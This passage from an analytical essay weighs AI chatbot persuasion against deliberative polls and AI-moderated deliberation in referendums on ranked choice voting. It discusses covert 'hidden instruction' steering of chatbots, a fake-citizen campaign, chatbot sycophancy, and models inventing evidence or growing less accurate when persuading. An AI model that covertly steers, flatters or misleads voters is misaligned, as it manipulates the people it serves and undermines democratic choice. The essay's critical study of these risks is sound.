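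The reform would still lose. If every voter used the chatbot, it would gain 20,000 votes. The 1-point estimate is imprecise. The true effect could plausibly be as high as 3.7 points, but that would still gain only 74,000 votes. The effect might be somewhat larger for a campaign that argues only for the reform, since hidden arguments appeared to move opponents of basic income more than supporters (0.057 compared with 0.022 standard deviations). But a voting system would come up in conversation less often than basic income.

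| Campaign | Voters reached | Effect at the vote | Votes switched | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts to everyone, 1% talk | 20,000 | 10 points | 2,000 | 46.1% |
| Two in five voters talk | 800,000 | 10 points | 80,000 | 50.0% |
| Two in five talk, a third of the effect lasts | 800,000 | 3.3 points | 26,700 | 47.3% |
| Everyone talks, a third of the effect lasts | 2,000,000 | 3.3 points | 66,700 | 49.3% |
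| Hidden instruction, half of voters use the chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1 point | 10,000 | 46.5% |
| Hidden instruction, everyone uses it | 2,000,000 | 1 point | 20,000 | 47.0% |

These results depend heavily on the proposal starting four points behind. If it started at 49.9%, it would need only about 2,000 voters to switch, and the texting campaign might just achieve that. Alaska kept ranked choice voting in 2024 by 743 votes, so a hidden instruction that gained 10,000 votes for repeal would have been enough to reverse the result.

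A reform group that starts further behind may do better to use AI to write leaflets. In the British experiments, a short written message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation, and a voter can read a leaflet without agreeing to a discussion. A mail campaign like Oregon's would convert 25,000 to 60,000 voters. The chatbot campaigns in the table convert that many only if they talk to hundreds of thousands of people.

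### When opponents have chatbots too

The calculation so far assumes that opponents of ranked choice voting do nothing, which is unlikely. They can hire the same texting companies and use the same models, and Waldron reports that chatbots can persuade people in either direction. If both sides reach the same number of voters with the same net effect, the effects cancel out and the proposal loses with 46%.

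The result is slightly different if each chatbot converts the same *share* of the other side's voters. If that share is 10%, the reformers gain 108,000 votes and lose 92,000, because there are more no voters to convert. The proposal rises to 46.8%. Equal persuasion of this kind moves the vote towards an even split, but the side that started behind stays behind unless half of all voters switch.

No published experiment seems to have had two opposing chatbots argue with the same voters about a ballot measure. In the elections that Lin and colleagues studied, they randomly assigned each participant to hear from only one side, so their results can't show what happens when a voter hears a good case for ranked choice voting and later a good case against it. The two might cancel out, or the voter might side with the later one, or dismiss both and vote no.

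*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. In two trials with representative American samples, AI conversations reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine and over immigration. In the first trial, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted for a month. AI can evidently bring opposing groups closer together, but the trials don't show whether a majority of the public would end up supporting a reform.

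It is also unclear whether chatbots are better at winning over opponents of a change or at talking supporters out of it. Strong opponents of the Massachusetts psychedelics measure moved much further than strong supporters, a pattern that would help reformers. But in the open conversation about basic income, supporters moved about twice as far as opponents, which would help campaigns against reform. Support for ranked choice voting may also be fragile, since many people who like the idea haven't yet heard about exhausted ballots. And if voters who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no, opponents can defeat it without winning the argument outright.

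If two-thirds of a conversation's effect disappears within a month, one conversation just before the vote gains as many votes as three held a month earlier. Suppose the reformers hold 400,000 conversations in early October, each with a 10-point effect, and a third of that effect lasts until the vote. They gain about 13,300 votes. Their opponents then hold 150,000 conversations in the last days of the campaign, with the same effect but no time for it to fade, and take back 15,000. The proposal finishes just below the 46% it started with, even though the reformers talked to more than twice as many voters.

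## What people conclude about reform when they deliberate

In a real campaign, voters hear arguments against a reform as well as for it. Researchers have often given groups of citizens both sides and plenty of time to discuss them. When Americans deliberated this way in 2023, support for ranked choice voting rose from a little under half to a little over half. Support for some other reforms rose less, and in Pennsylvania in 2025, support for ranked choice voting reached only 37%.

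### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford and Helena, an organisation that sponsors projects on public problems, run a series of American deliberative polls called America in One Room. The third, in June 2023, was entirely about democratic reform. Helena's *America in One Room* and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023) describe how it went.

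1. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited nearly 600 people to represent the American electorate. It also recruited a control group, who answered the same surveys but did not deliberate.
2. The participants gave their opinions on 76 proposals.
3. They received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, which a 17-member bipartisan council had checked.
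4. They met by video in small groups. An automated moderator managed the speaking turns and encouraged quiet people to talk.
5. Each group agreed on questions to put to a panel of experts with differing views.
6. After four rounds of discussion and questions, the participants answered the original survey again, in private.

The deliberation took 12 hours in all. Nobody asked the participants to vote as a group or to reach agreement.

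In *Can We Deliberate, Please?*, the journalist James Traub describes watching one of the groups. One participant, Amanda, thought ranked choice voting was a dumb idea and asked, "Who would remarry their least-favorite person?" Larry, who had clearly read the briefing, explained that voters could choose just one candidate if they wished. It was less clear whether the others had read it. Proportional representation, in which parties win seats roughly in line with their votes, confused the group.

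### Ranked choice voting in 2023

The researchers surveyed the participants again about three months later. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports the share in favour of each proposal in all three surveys.

| Proposal | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Republicans only | 32% | 40% | 38% |
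| Democrats only | 57% | 64% | 62% |
| Voting rights for people released from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Republicans only | 35% | 57% | 48% |
| Audits of a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Nonpartisan, unelected chief election officials | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| Keeping single-member districts | 46% | 40% | 39% |

The researchers asked about using ranked choice voting in primaries and general elections at the local, state and congressional levels. After deliberation, a majority supported it in all six cases, according to an essay by Fishkin and the Stanford political scientist Larry Diamond, quoted on Election Law Blog. Support was highest for state primaries, at 59% (FairVote's *Deliberative Democracy poll*).

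In the imaginary state, where the proposal starts at 46%, a nine-point gain among all voters would win comfortably, and the five points that remained three months later would still be enough. But deliberation did little to narrow the gap between the parties. On congressional primaries, Democrats were 25 points more favourable than Republicans before and 24 points after.

The follow-up study covers only proposals on which participants' opinions had still changed, relative to the control group's, after three months. This makes the effects of deliberation look more durable than they were across all 76 proposals.

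### Reforms that gained less

Proportional representation gained more support than ranked choice voting but still fell short of a majority. FairVote reports that support rose by 16 points to 46% for state legislatures and by 13 points to 43% for Congress. By contrast, opposition to a proposal to let party representatives challenge voters at the polls rose from 49% to 72%, and was still 59% three months later.

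The participants also disagreed about how to elect a president. *A Recent Experiment Points to the Future of Democracy* (Lee and Verma, 2024) reports that only 29% wanted to keep the Electoral College, in which electors chosen state by state pick the president. But just 27% of Republicans supported replacing it with a popular vote, compared with 61% of Democrats. Diamond was not surprised, because the parties' interests differ on this question (Stanford FSI's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*). This is discouraging for reformers, since party interests differ on many changes to electoral rules.

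The least favourable result for ranked choice voting came in June 2025, when 175 Pennsylvania voters deliberated over a long weekend in Philadelphia. Support for using the system in local elections rose, but only to 37%, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025). The share who thought it too complicated to use rose from 16% to 46%, and among Republicans from 21% to 59%. Explaining the system won over some voters but convinced many others that it was too complicated. This weakens the case for AI as cheap advocacy, which rests on the assumption that many voters reject a reform because nobody has explained it to them.

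It is unclear why Pennsylvanians were so much less keen than the national sample. They also discussed education, immigration, housing, health care and foreign affairs that weekend, so they had less time for voting systems. Opinion may have turned against reform after the defeats of 2024. The sample was also small, but its margin of error of about seven points is too little to explain the whole gap.

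Simpler proposals did better in Pennsylvania. Support for in-person early voting rose from 61% to 71%, and support for requiring photo identification rose from 68% to 73%. Term limits for state legislators had 78% support before and after deliberation. Top-two nonpartisan primaries ended with 61% support, but Votebeat (2025) reports that they lost a little support among Republicans and Democrats and gained support among independents, who would benefit most.

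In both polls, deliberation also reduced dissatisfaction with American democracy, from 72% to 54% in the national poll and from 75% to 54% in Pennsylvania. This could make deliberation less effective at building demand for reform, because people who feel better about the system may see less need to change it.

South Koreans moved much further towards proportional representation. In May 2023, 469 of them deliberated on parts of two weekends, and public television broadcast the proceedings (Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* (2023)). South Korea elects some legislators from single-member districts and others by proportional representation. Support for increasing the proportional share rose from 27% to 70%, but support for small single-member districts over larger multi-member ones also rose, from 43% to 56%. The participants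 seem to have wanted to keep the mixed system but make more of its seats proportional. At the 2024 election, however, the number of proportional seats fell from 47 to 46.

### What remained a year later

The first America in One Room, in September 2019, brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend. They discussed ordinary policy rather than electoral rules, but researchers followed them for longer. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) examined 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of a 0-to-10 scale. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of them. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government fund for every newborn child, fell from 62% to 21%. Each party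 also rated the other 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, while the control group's ratings hardly moved.

Most of these effects had faded ten months later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 proposals into a single scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average went from 4.14 to 3.87 over the weekend and then back to 4.05, and the lasting effect was negligible compared with the control group. The warmer feelings faded similarly. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter when the aim is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. However, the fading is a serious problem if those people have to vote on the question ten months later.

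The same study found an apparent effect on votes. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. The gap in the control group was 4 points. The researchers think the weekend made participants more engaged citizens, since they also followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their political opinions.

But the two groups differed from the start. The control group was somewhat more conservative, and the share with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher. To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to predict how people with given characteristics and opinions would vote. The participants still favoured Biden more than predicted, especially those with moderately liberal views, but people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may differ in ways that surveys don't capture. It would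 also be odd for a weekend that changed people's policy views so little to change so many votes.

### How far to trust these results

Critics have several reasons to doubt that deliberative polls reveal what an informed public would think. Their doubts also matter for AI, because *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses such polls as a standard for judging chatbots' influence.

Few people agree to take part. Traub reports that NORC contacted 30,000 people for the 2023 poll, so only about one in fifty ended up deliberating. The group Traub watched was disproportionately old and white, and two of its members had attended the 2019 event in Dallas, because Fishkin invites some people back. A sample can match the population in age, race and party and still contain too many people who enjoy political discussion. The 2019 event provides some evidence against this worry. Beforehand, participants and controls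 had almost identical views of people who strongly disagreed with them, and did equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions.

Organisers also have a lot of influence because they choose the proposals, briefing materials and experts. Some of those behind the 2023 poll wanted reform. Diamond told Stanford FSI that the results would "give momentum to reformers" working for ranked choice voting. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* lists the Thiry-O'Leary Foundation as a funder. Its co-founder Kent Thiry later helped lead the campaign for Colorado's unsuccessful 2024 proposal. The project's description of ranked choice voting was also not perfectly neutral. The project told participants that counting continues "until a candidate receives a majority of votes", but didn't mention that exhausted ballots drop out of the total.

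In the organisers' defence, people with opposing views check the materials for balance. After the 2019 event, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. The Pennsylvania result is better evidence against bias, because the same laboratory used the same method and got an answer that supporters of ranked choice voting would not have chosen. Replacing human moderators with software also seems to make little difference. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person, by video with a human moderator, or by video with an automated one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

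Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier polls separated reading from discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that reformers could not replace the discussions by sending everyone the briefing. It also fits the finding in *Support for Ranked Choice Voting across Race and Partisanship* that a brief explanation did not raise support. The experiments in which a 200-word AI message moved opinions by six points need not contradict this, because those messages argued for one side, while balanced information gives readers reasons to move in either direction.

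*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from a 2021 event in which participants from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political reforms, climate and the economy. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the link was stronger when people gave reasons and examples. Whether a statement contained anything new did not seem to matter. Even people who said nothing moved with their group, though slightly less. But the study did not assign arguments at random, so some groups may have spoken favourably because they were already changing their minds.

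People may also have changed their views to fit in with their group. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often makes groups more extreme, because members hear a lopsided set of arguments and don't want to stand out. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people at random, providing both sides' arguments and keeping the final survey private.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether deliberation simply moves everyone towards the average. If it did, people's ranking from most to least in favour of a proposal would stay the same. In two international polls that Meta sponsored, deliberation changed this ranking more than answering the survey twice did, on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. The spread of opinion sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened. These results count against a general drift to the middle but not against pressure within each small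 group, because the overall ranking would also change if one group talked its members into a proposal and another talked its members out of it.

### Comparison with campaign messages

Deliberation is less persuasive than a chatbot when measured by raw percentage-point gains. Twelve hours of deliberation raised support for ranked choice voting in congressional primaries by nine points, whereas a single conversation with Chen, Kalla and Le's chatbots raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 points. A mailed voting guide in Oregon gained one to three points.

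These figures measure different things. The chatbot argued for one side, so nearly all its influence pushed in the same direction. Deliberators heard both sides, and shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, so opinions may have changed much more than the net gain of nine points shows. Deliberators also gave the subject far more attention. Organisers pay them for their time, and 12 hours is 50 to 80 times as long as the typical AI conversations in the British experiments. The Oregon guides, by contrast, had to compete for attention with other post.

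It is also unclear whether the effects of deliberation last longer. A little over half of the gain in support for ranked choice voting in congressional primaries remained three months after deliberation, while about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months in the 2026 contest with debaters. But the deliberation figure comes from a list of only those changes that lasted, and the changes from the 2019 deliberation had mostly faded by ten months.

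Time is the main obstacle to using deliberation in a campaign. If deliberation produces a lasting gain of five points among those who take part, the reformers in the imaginary state would need 1.6 million of its 2 million voters to deliberate for 12 hours each. Stanford's platform hosted just over 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025, according to Gelauff and colleagues. Deliberation could win a referendum only if people who took no part were willing to follow those who did.

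### From 160 people to a whole province

In 1996, British Columbia's Liberals won the most votes but lost the election. In 2001, they won 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. Their government then set up a Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform and promised to hold a referendum on any change it proposed. Officials drew one man and one woman by lot from each of the 79 districts, then added two Indigenous members, for a total of 160.

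The assembly worked for most of 2004. Its members spent a series of weekends learning about electoral systems, held 50 public hearings, and received about 1,600 written submissions. In the autumn they compared the alternatives, including keeping plurality voting. Unlike a deliberative poll, the assembly had to make a collective decision, and it voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote.

This is a proportional form of ranked choice voting. Each district elects several members, and voters rank the candidates. Anyone who reaches a set quota of votes wins a seat, and votes beyond the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If seats remain, officials eliminate candidates one at a time, starting with the one who has the fewest votes, as in ordinary ranked choice voting. In a district with four seats, the quota is just over a fifth of the vote, so a party with a quarter of the votes can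 expect to win a seat.

On 17 May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal to adopt the single transferable vote, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. It failed because the government had required 60% of the total vote. In a second referendum in May 2009, support fell to 39.1%.

The 2005 result is remarkable for such an unfamiliar system, since American proposals for ranked choice voting have averaged about 46%. In *Deliberation, Information, and Trust* (2008), Cutler, Johnston and colleagues found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. Some had learned about the new system, while others knew little about it but trusted a body of ordinary people like themselves. This correlation doesn't show that knowing about the assembly changed votes, because people who already wanted change had more reason to follow its work.

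By 2009 the assembly was five years in the past, and the government now funded organised campaigns for and against the proposal. In 2005 voters had said yes or no to the assembly's recommendation, but in 2009 they chose between the new system and the existing one. The 2005 election had also produced a sizeable opposition, which made plurality voting look less unfair. Any of these changes could have reduced support for the proposal, and we can't tell from the two results which did. But an assembly's recommendation evidently doesn't decide how the public votes, and Ontario's voters also rejected their own assembly's proposal in 2007.

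The best-known success is Ireland's constitutional convention, made up of politicians and randomly chosen citizens. According to Traub, 79% of the convention backed a referendum on same-sex marriage, and voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015. Polls had found majority support before the convention met, so it may have done more to persuade the government to hold the vote than to shape public opinion, though many people credit it with the latter.

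Experiments provide cleaner evidence of an endorsement's effect. In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Influence Public Opinion?* (2018), Ingham and Levin told some survey respondents what a group of deliberating citizens had concluded, and these respondents' opinions moved towards the group's. An open campaign for ranked choice voting could honestly do the same by reporting an assembly's vote and its reasons. But the campaign would need an assembly that supported ranked choice voting, and whether voters should defer to an assembly is a separate question.

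Oregon has tried attaching such endorsements to real ballot measures. In 2010 a panel of 24 randomly selected voters spent five days studying a proposal for longer mandatory prison sentences, and 21 of them opposed it. The state printed the panel's findings and arguments in the official pamphlet it sends to every voter. In an online experiment reported in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018), voters who were shown the panel's statement knew more about the measure and were less likely to support it than voters who weren't. The statement combined a verdict with arguments, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them changed people's minds. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote, probably in part because many Oregonians never read that page of the pamphlet.

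## Whether talking with an AI resembles deliberation

When people discuss a policy with an ordinary chatbot, average opinion tends to move in the same direction as it does in a deliberative poll. But deliberation often brings people who disagree closer together, and talking to a chatbot doesn't seem to. We also can't tell much from the similar direction about whether the chatbot changed people's minds legitimately. AI may help deliberation more when it gets citizens to talk to each other.

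### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx created *DeliberationBench* to tell good AI influence from bad without deciding which political opinions are correct. They argue that a deliberative poll changes minds by a process that people can accept whatever the result. A chatbot that moves opinion in the same direction as such a poll offers some reassurance, but a shift in the opposite direction is a reason to investigate.

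The 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. Three were for ranked choice voting in general elections, at the local, state and congressional levels.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and gave each of them one topic. Participants rated the proposals on that topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic, for an average of ten minutes. The others, a control group, talked about travel.

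The models that discussed policy had no instructions to persuade participants. Their only standing instruction was to keep their name and maker secret, and participants began with an editable message asking the model to be a "discussion partner". The experiment therefore measured the influence of chatbots roughly as people normally encounter them.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Suppose deliberation had raised one proposal's rating by 0.8 points and lowered another's by 0.5. If the AI conversations had a similar influence, they should tend to raise the first rating and lower the second.

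The changes tended to go together. If there were no real association, chance would produce one this strong about one time in 50 for the political proposals and one time in 100 for the chatbot proposals. These figures are good evidence that an association exists, but they don't measure its strength. The researchers think they probably understated that strength, because random error in both sets of averages weakens the measured association.

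The control group showed no such association. This suggests that opinions changed because people discussed the topic, not because they answered the same questions twice or got used to a chatbot. But the control group had only about 85 people per topic, a third as many as the discussion group, so an association would have been harder to detect.

The results are weaker evidence about ranked choice voting in particular, because only about 255 people discussed it with a chatbot and the main test pools the three ranked choice proposals with 26 other political proposals. The overall association could be positive even if talking with a chatbot resembled deliberation on energy and taxes but not on voting systems.

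All six models influenced people in much the same way, although participants enjoyed some much more than others. Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging because it means no single model was pushing its users in an unusual direction. But a mistake shared by all the popular chatbots could mislead nearly everyone who uses them, whereas each small group in a deliberative poll hears from different people.

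### Disagreement did not shrink

In the original polls on American politics, deliberation reduced the spread of opinion (the standard deviation on the 0-to-10 scale) by 0.13 points on average. After the AI conversations, the spread on the same proposals was 0.11 points wider, though the chatbots may not have caused the widening, because the difference from the control group could be chance. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations.

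One possible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A Republican who discusses taxes with a Democrat will hear some disagreement, but a chatbot may mostly help each of them state their existing view more clearly. Walter's trials showed that chatbots can reduce polarisation when they are set up to do it, so the result may reflect how chatbots behave by default rather than what they can do.

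A narrower spread is also an imperfect sign of deliberation. Goyal and colleagues examined the four-country poll that supplied the chatbot proposals. On the median question, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated, but it also fell by 5.8% among people who answered the survey twice without deliberating. In an earlier international poll on virtual worlds, deliberation increased the variance on 39% of the questions. On ranked choice voting, 12 hours of deliberation in the 2023 poll left the gap between Republicans and Democrats almost as wide as before, so a chatbot that fails to narrow that gap does little worse.

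### Does the same direction make the influence legitimate?

A bad argument can lead to the same conclusion as a good one. Deliberation raised support for ranked choice voting in 2023, but a chatbot that did not mention exhausted ballots, or that invented a study in the system's favour, would probably raise support too. On those three proposals, the chatbot's conclusions would match the deliberators', and so would those of a hidden-instruction campaign.

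The researchers accept this. In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn that a model could move people in the "right" direction by giving faulty arguments or only one side. They want developers to use their measure alongside others, such as whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and whether it represents different viewpoints fairly.

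An honest chatbot could also do badly in this comparison. If it explained exhausted ballots, which the 2023 poll's description left out, it might lower support for ranked choice voting. Its effect would then differ from the poll's, even though it left people better informed. *DeliberationBench* concedes that an AI's influence may sometimes be better than a deliberative poll's, and recommends investigating large differences one at a time.

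The standard also depends on particular polls, and the researchers must assume that people in a different random sample would have changed their minds in roughly the same way. Comparing only the direction of opinion change can also miss a lot. Support for ranked choice voting, for example, rose in both the national and Pennsylvania polls but reached a majority only in the national one.

Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want companies to train models to match the polls. A model could earn a perfect score by steering its users towards a list of known answers, and the score would not show how it had persuaded them. The researchers treat the measure as an alarm that should go off if the correlation is zero or negative, and do not regard a perfect correlation as the ideal. They hope to run the measure on each new model with simulated users, and to repeat the experiment with real people only when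 the simulated results are unusual.

These results lend little support to an open campaign for ranked choice voting, because its chatbot would be an advocate and these models were not. The campaign could run the same comparison on its own chatbot, but it would have only one reform to compare. An advocate for that reform will nearly always push opinion towards it, so agreement with the 2023 poll would be almost no evidence that talking with the chatbot resembles deliberation.

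### The Habermas Machine

Other researchers use AI to help people deliberate with each other. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions should rest on free and equal discussion. It mediates for small groups, typically of about five people.

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
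2. A language model drafts many possible group statements that try to express what the members have in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings, much as officials would count a ranked ballot, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. The members rank these themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
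6. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people. Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's version, a modest majority. The AI produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

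Groups were less divided after the AI mediation, but not after members simply read one another's opinions, so the drafting and criticism seem to have helped. After the round of criticism, the AI's statements gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

The Habermas Machine includes citizens with opposing views, but they never speak to each other. They give their reasons to the software and see only the statement it produces, so nobody has to answer an opponent's question or defend a weak argument in front of others. When a group converges, it is hard to know whether its members understood each other or just accepted a well-written statement presented as their shared view.

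It also leaves out the balanced materials. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system does not inform participants and is meant for people who already know the subject. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample, in three weekly one-hour sessions, but *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that it had no fact-finding stage or expert testimony. People can say what they think about the voting age without much preparation, but they may misunderstand how vote transfers work, and the machine might then find common ground based on those misunderstandings.

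Another objection is that a system built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation. The philosopher Volpe, whose argument *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises, holds this view and denies that Habermas wanted deliberation organised around reaching consensus. A group can deliberate well and still disagree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests, as a partial answer, that a group statement can set out disagreement as well as agreement. A statement on ranked choice voting might report that members agree spoilers are a problem but disagree about whether preventing them justifies a more complicated count. That would be useful to know before a referendum, even if it didn't settle how anyone should vote.

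### Software that chairs the discussion

The automated moderator on Stanford's deliberation platform is designed to do much less than the Habermas Machine. Gelauff and colleagues modelled it on the rules that Fishkin's laboratory gives its human moderators, who may not express opinions, add information or push for agreement.

Participants meet by video in groups of about 8 to 15 and join a queue to speak. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds if someone else is waiting. The software privately encourages quiet members to contribute and can suggest an argument from the briefing materials that the group has neglected. It flags abusive language, and a human supervisor deals with serious problems. The group votes on when to move to the next item. The software doesn't summarise the discussion and has no name or personality, because the designers want participants to talk to each other.

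The software doesn't correct false statements either. If someone claims that ranked choice voting gives some people two votes, it may display relevant information from the briefing, but another participant or an expert has to correct the speaker. This is a weakness, though a moderator that judged what was true would have far more influence over the outcome.

This arrangement keeps the opposing citizens, the balanced materials and the need to give reasons in front of others. In the Finnish trial, opinions shifted about as much as they did with human moderators. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that almost all the participants considered the trial a success. Gelauff and colleagues say that an audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed the Finnish findings.

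Online deliberation mainly loses the time participants spend together between sessions. Gelauff and colleagues admit that they haven't been able to reproduce the friendliness that develops over coffee and shared meals. People also drop out of online events more easily, and some have no quiet room or reliable connection.

AI moderators would allow deliberation on a larger scale. If all 2 million voters in the imaginary state deliberated in groups of ten, they would need 200,000 groups, and no organiser could train that many moderators. Software could chair all the groups, but it couldn't make people attend.

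### Preparing people to talk

AI can also help people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, which of their beliefs they knew to be true, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. All participants then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, by text in groups of three.

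The groups that prepared with the chatbot had better discussions, with more developed reasons and more effort to find agreement. About 62% of them scored above the median group that watched the video. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

The same model coached the participants and graded their discussions, so it may have given higher scores to people who argued in the way it had encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against a second model and a sample of human judgements and found good agreement, which makes this less likely.

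The chatbot affected when people changed their minds more than how much they changed them. After the preparation, 30% of those who had talked to it had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, the average change was about the same in all three conditions. Opinions within groups moved closer together during the discussion in every condition, which fits the suspicion that *DeliberationBench* lacked other people to deliberate with. But every group had a discussion, so the experiment can't show how much of this would have happened without one.

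An earlier experiment had a similar result. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each political argument an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents argue for their views in public, but neither changed its position on the policy. Tools like these might give ranked choice voting a fairer hearing, but reformers couldn't count on them to win the 80,001 converts they need.

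## When does AI advocacy become manipulation?

The fake-citizen campaign is plainly manipulative, and the open campaign seems not to be. The one-sided tailored campaign is harder to judge because its claims are all true but carefully selected. It is manipulative under some of the definitions philosophers have proposed but not under others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration are typical examples. Political scientists also use the word for tactics such as gerrymandering, which change the choice people face rather than their minds. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) calls this situational manipulation. Missouri's 2024 measure, which combined bans on ranked choice voting and noncitizen voting, may be an example. A persuasive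 chatbot acts on people's minds instead, so judging whether it manipulates them requires a definition of psychological manipulation.

### Three definitions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The vulnerabilities can be biases that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or one person's particular fears, which online data may reveal. Hiding the influence matters because people can make allowances for an influence they know about.

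Critics point out that a child who nags for ice cream hides nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that most apparent cases of open manipulation are failed attempts at concealment, but it is hard to believe that the nagging child is trying to conceal anything.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes manipulation as leading people astray through three "levers": belief, desire and emotion. A manipulator tries to make one of these fall short of its ideal. A belief ought to be true, for example, and an emotion ought to suit the situation. In 2020 Noggle defined manipulation more briefly as "the attempt to get someone to adopt any faulty mental state". A campaign that deliberately made voters furious about a trivial flaw in plurality voting would therefore be manipulating them, even if it told no lies.

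Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether a belief or emotion is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 account, the manipulator must regard it as faulty, so someone who sincerely passes on a false statistic is mistaken but not manipulative. Others prefer an objective test. Noggle's account gives the sponsor of an AI campaign an excuse, because the sponsor may not know what the chatbot wrote in a million conversations. But a sponsor can't keep using that excuse if it knows that models tend to become less accurate when pushed to persuade.

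Michael Klenk's definition leaves less room for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Klenk thinks that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to think, feel or act as the manipulators wish. On his view, they needn't hide anything or want anybody to make a mistake.

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to a pure case when they had a chatbot send whichever draft reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Many of those replies probably contained good reasons, but the selection process didn't check for them.

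*Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) reports Klenk's suggestion that AI systems may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. If so, the open campaign would be manipulative whatever its chatbot wrote. But the people who run the campaign can take the care that a model may be incapable of, by writing the arguments themselves, throwing out the bad ones and reading a sample of the conversations.

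### The verdict on each campaign

All three definitions cover the fake-citizen campaign. It hides who is speaking, and it exploits people's tendency to follow the crowd, which Susser and colleagues list among the biases manipulators use. It also gives voters false beliefs about how many people support the reform. Invented support gives voters no reason to look at a proposal more favourably, although real support might give them a weak one.

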